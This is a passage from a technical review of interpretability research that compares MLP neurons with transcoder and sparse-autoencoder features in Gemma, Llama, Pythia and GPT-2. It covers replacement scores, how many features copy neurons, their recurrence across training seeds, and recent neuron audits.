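Both terms are necessary because squared error doesn't account for which errors affect the predictions, and with KL alone the SAE can reach the right predictions through different internal activations, which makes its reconstructions worse. The short finetune gained slightly more than full training on KL, so finetuning transcoders in a similar way need not take much compute.

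*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps a Gemma Scope SAE fixed and trains a small update to the language model around it. This removed 30 to 55 per cent of the increase in prediction loss that the SAE had caused. If a correction reduced the dictionaries' KL by the same proportion, the best TopK transcoder in the table would fall from 0.77 to between 0.35 and 0.54, and the low-L0 Gemma Scope transcoder from 4.59 to between 2.1 and 3.2. Gains of this size could eliminate a modest lead for neurons but not a large one. The estimate is rough because the study changed the model rather than the dictionary and used SAEs instead of transcoders.

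Training on KL can also make a replacement look better than it is. If the corrections in all layers train together, a later one can learn to compensate for an earlier one's errors, and the predictions improve even though neither replacement layer is more faithful to the original. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reports a related weakness in tests on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It compares transcoders, including some trained end to end, with the paper's own method, which splits a model's weights into simple parts. The methods trained end to end were less robust when the evaluation differed from the training set-up. The neuron corrections might have the same weakness, and replacing one layer at a time would be a simple check.

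However, the correction is small. The map has about 0.5 per cent as many weights as a transcoder with 262,144 features, and it does not change the neurons' input weights, whereas KL finetuning of the transcoder could adjust more than a billion weights. A fairer test would train the same map, with the same loss, on the output of each public transcoder. Until someone does this, the evidence shows that lightly corrected neurons predict better than transcoders trained on reconstruction, but not that they would beat transcoders trained on KL.

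### Replacement scores

An attribution graph shows how active units contribute to one prediction. Its error nodes have no inputs and so no explanation. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the prediction can be traced back to the input tokens without ending at an error node. Ameisen and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight.
2. Scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
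3. Add up the strengths of all paths between nodes, B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Add up the entries of B that lead from input tokens to the predicted token.

This is equivalent to a random walk backwards from the prediction, in which the walk is more likely to follow stronger edges. The score is the probability that the walk reaches an input token before it reaches an error node.

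Long paths lower the replacement score. If 10 per cent of the influence at each step comes from error nodes, a three-step path avoids them 73 per cent of the time, but a seven-step path does so only 48 per cent of the time. Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths because one feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. In one of Anthropic's examples, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. In another, the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones.

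Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders on 30 prompts, using the same number of active units per token for both. In the practical range of 10 to 100 units, Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. With all neurons active, the score is 1, because there is no error for the error nodes to represent.

Despite its name, the replacement score is closer to FVU than to KL, and Shabalin and Piotrowski classify it as a measure of reconstruction. The error nodes restore what the units miss, so mistakes don't build up from layer to layer as they do when the replacement runs alone. This helps explain why the low-L0 Gemma Scope transcoder can score among the best despite its poor KL. The neuron graphs also seem to use unmodified neurons, without the trained map.

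Even transcoders leave much unexplained. Across larger sets of prompts, the median score for the low-L0 Gemma Scope 2 transcoders fell from 0.62 in Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, to 0.49 in the 27B model, which has 62. Longer paths through the deeper model could account for some of this decline. The cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B both scored 0.66.

A graph with a lower score can still help find useful neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski used neuron graphs to study why Gemma 3 27B expresses distress when a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. They found 41 neurons that seemed related to distress and multiplied each one's output weights by −4. The share of conversations that a judge rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress fell from 66 to 31 per cent, while scores on two general benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, did not change. They did not repeat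 the experiment with transcoder features, so the result does not show that neuron graphs are the better tool.

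## How many transcoder features are copies of neurons, and what are the rest?

In the later layers of Gemma and Llama, many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, so the two sets of units compared so far partly overlap. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these copies neuron features. Neuron features are a minority in every public transcoder the two researchers measured, but in many late layers they account for more than half of all feature activations.

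It is harder to say what the other features are. When training is repeated, most of them change completely in one type of transcoder, but tens of thousands reappear in another.

### What counts as a copy

To count as a neuron feature, a transcoder feature must have an encoder close to one of a neuron's two effective encoders, w_up + w_gate or w_up − w_gate, and a decoder close to the same neuron's output direction. "Close" means a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis.

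Matches this good don't happen by chance. The residual stream of Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Even the best match among 20,480 random directions, one for each sign-split neuron, would have a cosine of only about 0.09. But "copy" is only approximate at these thresholds. The share of a feature's squared length that lies along the neuron's direction is the squared cosine, so it is 49 per cent at a cosine of 0.7 and 81 per cent at 0.9.

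The thresholds have some basis in the data. Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted the encoder and decoder cosines of every feature and found that most transcoders had a separate cluster of features with high values on both. The cut-off that best isolated this cluster ranged from 0.6 to 0.9.

They also checked whether the copies fire when their neurons do. For 238 features of a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder whose decoders closely matched a neuron, they used the neuron's activation to predict whether the feature would fire. The median AUC was about 0.98 or higher for features with an encoder cosine of at least 0.7, but only about 0.61 to 0.66 for the rest. A feature can therefore write almost the same vector as a neuron while firing on different text, so it should count as a copy only if both its encoder and its decoder match the neuron.

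### Prevalence in Gemma and Llama

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how common neuron features are in two ways. One uses a threshold of 0.6 at a single layer, two thirds of the way through the model. The other uses a threshold of 0.7 and averages over the second half of the layers. The table gives neuron features as a percentage of the dictionary and of all feature activations.

| Model and transcoder | Features per layer | Dictionary, 0.6 | Activations, 0.6 | Dictionary, 0.7 | Activations, 0.7 |
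|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, low L0 | 262,144 | 5.9 | 57.9 | 3.6 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 1B, high L0 | 262,144 | 9.1 | 57.5 | 6.7 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 4B, low L0 | 262,144 | 8.9 | 63.8 | 7.2 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 4B, high L0 | 262,144 | 12.7 | 66.6 | 11.2 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 12B, low L0 | 262,144 | 15.6 | 73.7 | 10.7 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B, low L0 | 262,144 | 37.1 | 82.8 | 17.7 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer | 16,384 | 28.7 | 49.3 | 21.7 | 35 |
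| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 39.4 | 64.9 | 31.1 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 16.2 | 59.2 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer | 32,768 | 13.0 | 38.0 | 7.2 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, skip | 131,072 | 11.7 | 54.8 | – | – |

By the stricter measure, which covers 13 transcoders, neuron features account for more than half of late-layer activations in seven. In the four Qwen 3 transcoders, they make up 14 to 55 per cent of activations.

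The choice of measure explains much of the apparent difference between Gemma and Llama. The narrower Llama 3.1 8B transcoder falls from 65 per cent of activations on the first measure to 34 per cent on the second, and Gemma 3 12B falls by just as much. Llama 3.1 8B is level with Gemma 3 4B on the first measure but about 20 points behind it on the second. The measures differ in both threshold and layers, so it is unclear from these figures which matters more.

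The low values for Llama 3.2 1B partly reflect the type of transcoder. At the same depth and threshold, neuron features make up 38 per cent of activations in its cross-layer transcoder and 55 per cent in its skip transcoder. A neuron writes only to its own layer's output, so a feature that writes mainly to later layers is unlikely to copy one. In both cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers matched neurons less well.

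Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of transcoder features that are copies of neurons rises from 5.9 per cent in the 1B model to 37.1 per cent in the 27B model. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to larger models having more neurons per layer while the dictionary stays the same width. That seems to be only part of the explanation, since the number of neurons triples but the number of copies rises about sixfold, from 15,000 to 97,000. The 27B layer has only 43,008 sign-split neurons, so many of them must have several copies.

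Neuron features are much rarer in early layers. In attribution graphs for Gemma 3 4B, they make up 25 per cent of the feature nodes in the first third of the model, 39 per cent in the middle third and 60 per cent in the last. Among the ten most influential features per token, the early share drops to 13 per cent and the late share stays at 60. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that early neurons are more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

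### Why an earlier study found so few matches

Ye and colleagues had compared neurons and transcoder features in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and reached an apparently opposite conclusion. For each feature of the Gemma Scope transcoder, they looked for the neuron with the most similar output direction. For 66 per cent of features, the highest cosine similarity was below 0.3, and hand-checked pairs below that level almost never had the same meaning. Only 527 features, or 3.2 per cent, had a match above 0.9. Conversely, 41 per cent of neurons had no feature with a cosine similarity of 0.3 or more.

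The contrast arises mainly because Ye and colleagues counted dictionary entries, while the headline figures in Shabalin and Piotrowski are shares of activations. Suppose 100 of a dictionary's 1,000 features copy neurons. If each copy fires on one token in 10 and each of the others on one token in 100, an average token activates ten copies and nine other features. The copies then make up 10 per cent of the dictionary but 53 per cent of the activations. The ratio of firing rates is similar in the low-L0 transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, where neuron features fire about 12 times as often as other features, excluding those that never fire.

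In both studies, most dictionary features are not copies of neurons. A random sample will therefore contain mostly features with no matching neuron, but the features in the late layers of a circuit are often mostly copies.

The matching rules also differ. Ye and colleagues looked for the highest cosine and did not split neurons by sign. They would therefore have missed a feature that perfectly copied a neuron's negative side, since its cosine with that neuron's output direction would be −1. They also describe no correction for Gemma's normalisation after the MLP, which can distort the cosines. But they compared only decoders, which is more lenient than requiring both the encoder and decoder to match.

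The share of neurons with a matching feature also depends on the transcoder's width. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that 78 per cent of neurons had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in a TopK transcoder with 32,768 features, and 93 per cent did in one with 262,144. The transcoder in the earlier study had only 16,384 features for 9,216 neurons.

Ye and colleagues then labelled samples of matched and unmatched neurons and features by hand. Of 50 matched pairs, 23 had a clear pattern. Only 9 of 50 neurons with no matching feature did, which suggests that transcoders tend to copy the clearer neurons. Among the unmatched transcoder features, 20 did, although the published counts for this group add up to 43 instead of 50. The unmatched features were about as easy to interpret as the copies, at least for one rater.

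They suggest that the transcoder may have split complicated neurons into simpler parts, which would then point in new directions, or that it may have learned features the layer doesn't use. A missing match does not settle the question, because an experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski shows that a network can imitate a layer quite well without copying its neurons. They trained new gated MLPs to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. A network with the same number of neurons could have copied the layer exactly but matched only 73 per cent of its neurons. One with an eighth as many matched 0.9 per cent and still explained about 85 per cent of the variance in the layer's output.

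### Do the features respond to changes as the layer does?

One test of the remaining features is whether the transcoder reacts to small changes in its input the way the MLP does. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this reaction. Its entry in row r and column c is the rate at which output coordinate r changes as input coordinate c changes. For the two networks it is

J_MLP = Σ_i d_i (∇a_i)ᵀ, summed over all neurons

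J_TC = Σ_f d_f e_fᵀ, summed over the active features

where d_f and e_f are the decoder and encoder directions of feature f. Each neuron or feature contributes one term, so it is possible to keep some features and leave out the rest.

Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

alignment = ⟨J_MLP, J_TC⟩ / (‖J_MLP‖ ‖J_TC‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the MLP passes on two coordinates unchanged and the transcoder passes on only the first, the alignment is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the transcoder instead sends only the second coordinate to the first output, the alignment is 0.

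Shabalin and Piotrowski found an alignment of about 0.3 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, both for all features together and for neuron features alone. The other features reached only about 0.05. Neuron features alone also did as well as the full dictionary in the late layers of other Gemma Scope 2 transcoders. The layer's own neurons, pruned to the same number of active units, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

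Features chosen for their resemblance to neurons are bound to align with the MLP's Jacobian, because the Jacobian is a sum of neuron terms. The low score of the other features is more informative, because the test does not favour single neurons over combinations. For example, if two neurons are active with orthogonal directions and equal strength, a feature that copies one of them has an alignment of 0.71, and so does a feature whose encoder and decoder are both the average of the two neurons' directions. If most of the other features were faithful combinations of a few active neurons, they should therefore have scored above 0.05.

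The test provides little evidence about large changes, though. A feature could output the correct vector whenever the word "security" appears and still respond wrongly to a tiny change in the input. The other features also clearly contribute something, since transcoders reconstruct the layer's output much better than pruned neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they tested only this first-order faithfulness, and only on JumpReLU transcoders. They tested Gemma 3, not Llama.

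### Do the same features come back after retraining?

If a dictionary finds units that really exist in the model, training it again with a different random seed should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied this test to an SAE with 131,000 features for an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared between seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

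Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, each with 64 active features per token. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature with encoder and decoder cosine similarities to it above 0.7. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Width | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
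|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 94% | 9% |
| 65,536 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 94% | 6% |
| 131,072 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 94% | 5% |
| 262,144 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 89% | 3% |
| about 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 91% | 1% |

Neuron features nearly always recur, while other features rarely do. Making the dictionary 32 times wider adds only about 12,000 recurring features, which brings the total close to the layer's 20,480 sign-split neurons. In SAEs of the same layer's MLP output, 83 per cent of neuron features recur, compared with 1.2 per cent of the others.

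In these transcoders, however, neuron features account for only 13 to 25 per cent of activations, far below the share in the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders. Most of what appears in one of their circuits comes from features that would not reappear if the transcoder were trained again.

The result does not hold for JumpReLU, the activation function that Gemma Scope 2 uses. At a width of 262,144, a JumpReLU transcoder for the same layer had about 67,000 recurring features and only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four fifths of the recurring features were not copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these features, which are the clearest evidence against treating everything except neuron features as an accident of training.

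Features that don't recur across seeds may also reflect something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream with different seeds. Removing unstable features did little harm to reconstruction or prediction, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But the unstable features of different SAEs lay in largely the same subspace.

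This can happen when the data determine a subspace but not the axes within it. In a four-dimensional subspace, one SAE might use the four coordinate axes, while another might use four perpendicular directions, such as (½, ½, ½, ½), that each have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every axis. No feature in one SAE would match a feature in the other at a cosine threshold of 0.7, although both sets span the same subspace. The shared subspace in GPT-2 is broad, with an effective dimension about 60 per cent of that of the whole space, so it gives only a rough idea of what the features describe. Nobody has reported the same analysis for the transcoders of Gemma or Llama.

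### How much of a feature is left over from its random start?

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each feature's encoder direction in a trained TopK transcoder with 262,144 features to its random initial direction. For neuron features, the median cosine was close to zero, which means that training had replaced the initial direction. For the other features, the median was 0.48 and some cosines were above 0.8, so these features had kept much of their random initial direction.

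This could make features look less reproducible than they are. Suppose a trained encoder is a mixture of its starting direction and a learned direction, and has a cosine of c with the start. Suppose also that two training runs learn exactly the same direction. Because their random starts are nearly orthogonal, the cosine between the two trained encoders is

(√(1 − c²))² = 1 − c²

This falls below 0.7 once c exceeds 0.55. The values of c for non-neuron features were spread almost evenly over the whole range, so close to half of these features would fail the recurrence test for this reason alone. But only 3 per cent of them recurred, so leftover randomness in the encoder can't be the whole explanation.

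The pattern also depends on the training method. In a JumpReLU transcoder with the same initial encoder scale, most of the features that still fired had moved far from their starting points, whether or not they matched a neuron.

Neuron initialization can also raise the number of matches. It starts each feature's encoder at the effective encoder of a random sign-split neuron, plus a little noise, and its decoder at zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to some neuron from 11 to 92 per cent, and the equivalent share for decoders from 12 to 93 per cent.

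The high encoder figure mostly shows that training left the encoders close to their initial values. The decoder figure is more interesting because the decoders had to learn their directions from scratch. Still, it is unsurprising for a feature that fires with a neuron to learn a similar output direction. About 69 per cent of the features also did not reach 0.6 on both the encoder and decoder sides.

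Reconstruction error was only slightly higher with neuron initialization, so very different encoders can work about equally well. The number of neuron features therefore depends on the initialization as well as on the model. With random initialization, some features that behave like neurons may go uncounted because their encoders still contain too much noise.

### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

The comparison is more concrete for a computation that researchers already understand at the level of neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

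The sum was located with a method that learns a small subspace of the residual stream. Copying its contents from one prompt to another should change the answer predictably. For example, copying from the August question into an addition prompt can make the model answer 14. The sum appears just after the MLP in layer 18, where 28 of the 14,336 neurons compute it.

Each of these neurons responds periodically to the sum. One with period 2 distinguishes odd from even sums, and one with period 10 responds the same way to 4, 14 and 24. Together, neurons with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 can identify the sum.

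Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same mechanism in three transcoders of this layer. They selected every feature for which

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

was at least 0.4, where d is the feature's decoder direction and the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the 16-dimensional subspace. A random direction would score about 0.06. They found between 48 and 87 features in each transcoder, covering the same periods as the neurons.

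In the wider Llama Scope transcoder, 63 of the 87 selected features had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with one of the 28 neurons, and the other 24 matched less well. The closely matched features also responded to pairs of numbers much as their neurons did, with an average correlation of 0.78. To test the features' effect, the researchers subtracted each feature's contribution from the layer's output.

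| Removed from the layer's output | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 selected features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| The 63 closely matched features, at double strength | 43.7% |
| The other 24 features | no noticeable change |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 63 closely matched features are the ones that matter for addition and that the other 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. The first claim is well supported. The second is harder to reconcile with the table. Removing the 24 alone has no effect, but removing the 63 causes a 19-point drop and removing all 87 causes a 64-point drop. The 24 therefore seem to matter a great deal once the others are gone, even though only ten of them fire on addition prompts. They may partly duplicate the output of the closely matched features.

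The case also favours neurons because it starts with a mechanism that researchers had already found in individual neurons. It shows that a transcoder can rediscover such a mechanism using two or three times as many units.

### Position in a line of text

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track a character's position in a line, which helps the model predict line breaks. Each feature fires most strongly around one position. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar units in Gemma 3 4B by wrapping passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters and plotting the average activity of every neuron and transcoder feature against position in the line.

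In layer 20, seven of the eight features with the cleanest peaks each followed the curve of a single neuron, and most of these also matched their neuron's weights. The eighth had a broader curve that resembled those of hundreds of neurons, but no neuron had a similar encoder.

These were the eight clearest examples. Across all layers, 142 features passed a looser test for having a peak, and only 27 (19 per cent) were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the looser test too permissive because it accepts any feature with a single bump. The stricter selection could favour neuron features if they tend to have the sharpest peaks.

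One neuron in layer 21 had two matching features, with peaks slightly offset from its own. If the model represents position in the line smoothly, a dictionary can divide it into any number of overlapping pieces. The number of features then depends on the dictionary and may not correspond to separate units in the model.

### Where features resolve an ambiguity

The case for features that are not copies of neurons is strongest where the neurons are ambiguous. In the probing tests, Gemma Scope 2 had features for many two-word phrases that no single neuron in Gemma 3 4B represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe another example, in which Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red".

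Three neurons in layer 22 are active on the Russian word. Neuron 5039 fires on "red" but also on "transparent", neuron 7405 fires on many colour words, and neuron 10102 fires on "red", "ted" and "teddy". None of them responds only to "red", but "red" is the only word in these lists that activates all three, so a unit that combines them can be specific to it.

One of their TopK transcoders had learned such units. Two of its features had only "red" among their strongest examples, and a few neurons were enough to approximate their decoders. For the first feature, the best combination of four neurons was

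0.68 × neuron 5039 + 0.38 × neuron 7405 + 0.15 × neuron 10100 + 0.09 × neuron 4137

with a cosine of 0.85 to the feature, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. For the second feature, four neurons raised the cosine from 0.58 to 0.78.

The Gemma Scope transcoder was less helpful because its circuit on this prompt contained only copies of the three neurons, including one that mixed "red" with "transparent" as neuron 5039 does. Whether a transcoder resolves an ambiguity therefore depends on its training. This evidence comes from a single prompt, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents "red" or the phrases as separate units.

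Many of the other features also seem to have some connection to neurons. For each feature in the low-L0 Gemma Scope transcoder, the researchers found the neuron with the most similar encoder. When the feature fired, this neuron was among the 128 most active 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. Even if the matched neuron were always in the top 128 for features that copy neurons, the figure for the remaining features would still be about 57 per cent, assuming the average gives each feature equal weight.

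They also trained a transcoder in which each neuron gets 16 features, which can fire only when that neuron is among the most active. This restriction raised the fraction of variance unexplained only modestly, from 0.195 to 0.221. Most of what an ordinary transcoder reconstructs can therefore also be reconstructed by dividing each neuron's activations into more specific groups. This doesn't prove that the original model has this structure, because training can impose it.

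### Learning combinations of neurons directly

If useful features are combinations of a few neurons, a method could look for those combinations in the MLP activations instead of learning new directions from scratch. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, do this for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. They collect the neuron activations on many tokens in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as

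A ≈ ZY, with every entry of Y at least zero

Each column of Z is a feature, represented as a list of neuron weights. Each column of Y gives the strength of every feature on one token. The weights in Z can be negative, which suits gated neurons. Training alternates between updating Z and updating Y. It keeps only the largest weights in each feature so that each feature uses relatively few neurons.

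Suppose one feature uses neurons 1 and 2, with weights (1, 1, 0), and another uses neurons 1 and 3, with weights (1, 0, 1). On "red", the activations might be (4, 4, 0), which is four times the first feature. On "transparent", they might be (3, 0, 3), which is three times the second. Neuron 1 is active on both words, but the factorisation separates them by which other neuron is active. For text about red glass, activations of (5, 2, 3) would be twice the first feature plus three times the second.

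Each feature is a combination z of neurons, so it writes the vector W_down z. This vector comes from the model's own weights, whereas a transcoder's decoder is trained only to approximate the layer's output.

Shafran and colleagues first tested whether features detect the concepts they seem to represent. A language model described each feature and wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. The score was

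log(average similarity on fitting sentences / average similarity on neutral sentences)

where similarity is the highest cosine between the feature and the activations at any token of a sentence. More than three quarters of the features scored above zero, and overall they did about as well as the public SAEs for MLP outputs.

The larger difference was in steering. The researchers amplified a feature, using seven strengths and both signs, while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model rated each continuation for fluency and how well it expressed the concept. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the combinations of neurons beat SAE features at every layer tested. They also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average representation of neutral text from that of text about the concept.

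The steering comparison is uneven because Shafran and colleagues learned only 100 features per layer, while the 100 random features they compared them with came from dictionaries of tens of thousands. A method limited to 100 features is likely to find broad, common concepts, which may be easier to express after "I think that" than the narrow ones in a large dictionary. SAEs of the same small size, trained on the same data, also did worse, but the researchers had trouble training them and think better tuning might help.

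They did not steer with single neurons, so the experiment shows an advantage over SAE features but not over neurons. They also tried at most 400 features per layer, too few to cover something like the 1,500 two-word phrases in the probing test. This method might also find different features from different random starts, which they mention but did not test.

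## Is the gap between neurons and features smaller than in GPT-2?

Neurons in Gemma and Llama look much easier to interpret than GPT-2's did in 2023, but most of the improvement seems to come from changes in the tests, because GPT-2's own neurons also look much better with current methods. When Ye and colleagues ran one benchmark on all three model families, features scored only slightly higher than neurons, and they reported no exception for GPT-2.

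### Where the low opinion of neurons came from

In 2023, OpenAI scored GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, puts the share of interpretable neurons in that project at about 1.7 per cent by its most generous measure, or roughly 5,200 neurons. (Cammarata started the project while at OpenAI.)

A neuron counted as interpretable only if its description scored above 0.7, a demanding threshold. Choi and colleagues' descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a mean score of 0.61 on a similar test, so many of those would have failed too. The OpenAI project did not score a sparse autoencoder, so its result shows how poorly GPT-4's descriptions fitted neurons, but not how much better they would have fitted features.

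Later in 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic compared neurons and features directly in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. A rater scored neurons and features from 0 to 14 without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

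The comparison was fair to neurons in two ways that later comparisons often weren't. It used MLP activations instead of MLP outputs, and the model's ungated neurons had no large negative activations that the rater could have missed. But a one-layer model with 512 neurons is very different from GPT-2, let alone Llama.

Less of this evidence comes from GPT-2 than its reputation suggests. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small but left neurons out of their blind test. The large circuit gap that Marks and colleagues found was in Pythia-70M and came from raw coordinates of layer outputs. Neither study shows how large the gap between neurons and features is in GPT-2.

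### One benchmark for old and new models

Ye and colleagues come closest to a like-for-like comparison. They ran SAEBench on GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M as well as on Gemma and Llama, and used GPT-4o to write and test the descriptions for every model. For GPT-2, they also tested the transcoders from Dunefsky and colleagues, which addresses the omission in the earlier study.

The results for the two older models appear in plots but not in tables, and the summary covers all five models together. Features do slightly but consistently better on automated descriptions and on spurious correlation removal. Neurons do better on absorption, and the two are about level on sparse probing. Both do badly on RAVEL causality. On most metrics, the difference between neurons and features is much smaller than the variation between layers and runs.

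By that standard, the gap between neurons and features is within the spread in every model and does not clearly shrink from GPT-2 to Llama. The spread is wide enough to hide a change of several points, but a gap as large as the one in Anthropic's one-layer model should have been obvious, even though SAEBench compresses large differences.

The choice of SAEs should also have widened the gap in GPT-2, because wider SAEs generally get higher description scores. GPT-2's SAEs have about 32,000 features for a layer of 3,072 neurons, or more than ten features per neuron, while those for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B have only about two per neuron.

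Ye and colleagues list neuron scores for seven Pythia models in the same table as the scores for Gemma and Llama. All seven Pythia models have ungated MLPs.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Descriptions, all neurons | Descriptions, top 10 | Sparse probing, all neurons | Sparse probing, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 0.727 | 0.766 | 0.802 | 0.717 |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 0.734 | 0.731 | 0.826 | 0.779 |
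| Pythia-410M | 4,096 | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.765 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.812 | 0.770 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 10,240 | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.850 | 0.783 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.870 | 0.807 |
| Pythia-12B | 20,480 | 0.693 | 0.698 | 0.818 | 0.735 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9,216 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.827 | 0.768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.876 | 0.832 |

Without thresholding, Gemma's neurons are no easier to describe than those of Pythia-2.8B, the nearest Pythia model in size. Llama's are somewhat easier to describe than those of Pythia-6.9B. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons per token raises the scores of Gemma and Llama by about 0.06 but changes those of the six larger Pythia models by less than 0.01. After thresholding, Gemma leads Pythia-2.8B by 0.07 and Llama leads Pythia-6.9B by 0.11. Both leads are well above the 0.016 that Chanin considers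 necessary for a reliable difference on this metric.

This is the best evidence that the newer models' neurons are easier to describe, at least at high activations. The advantage does not extend to sparse probing, where untreated neurons in Pythia-2.8B score higher than Gemma's and those in Pythia-6.9B score within 0.01 of Llama's.

The gap between neurons and features may be smaller in the newer models. An SAE for Llama scores 0.817 on descriptions, only 0.01 above the top-10 neurons. If an SAE for Pythia-6.9B scored about 0.8, that model's top-10 neurons would score 0.1 lower. This comparison is hypothetical because Ye and colleagues didn't test SAEs on the larger Pythia models.

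### The neuron audits of late 2026

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers had badly misjudged neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata used modern AI tools to re-examine GPT-2 XL and found that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. In the gated model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles (neurons split by sign) have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

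GPT-2 XL did not change between the two audits, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from the method. At most 20 points could reflect a real difference between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B. With a sample of 500, the margin of error on the GPT-2 figure is about 4 points, but the 20-point difference is still uncertain because the two audits might not have applied the same standard.

The standard also differs from OpenAI's in 2023, which was whether a description accurately predicted activations. Cammarata asks whether the things that activate a neuron belong together. thezvi points out that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are therefore not directly comparable.

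Some neurons are simpler than they look. For example, Cammarata found one in a frontier language model that fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. After decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali, Cammarata found "pr" words there too, so the neuron had only one meaning.

Other cases depend on what counts as a single job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization, in which each new meaning grows out of an earlier one. On this view, the neuron has one job with related extensions. But if a third of the texts that activate it contain "do it yourself", a description that mentions only "iy" would miss them all, and its accuracy on a balanced detection test would be at most 0.83.

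Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks that several of the examples still look polysemantic and that the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The most famous example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a V-shape detector, because it also responds to fox faces and pointed flames, while rounded shapes suppress it.

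The V-shape account has the advantage of making testable predictions about new images. But Nanda's objection matters for any comparison with learned features, because someone reading a circuit needs to know whether the neuron is responding to a cat or a car, and they cannot tell this from the label "V shape". A dictionary with separate features for the two would be more useful here, even if the neuron has a coherent meaning.

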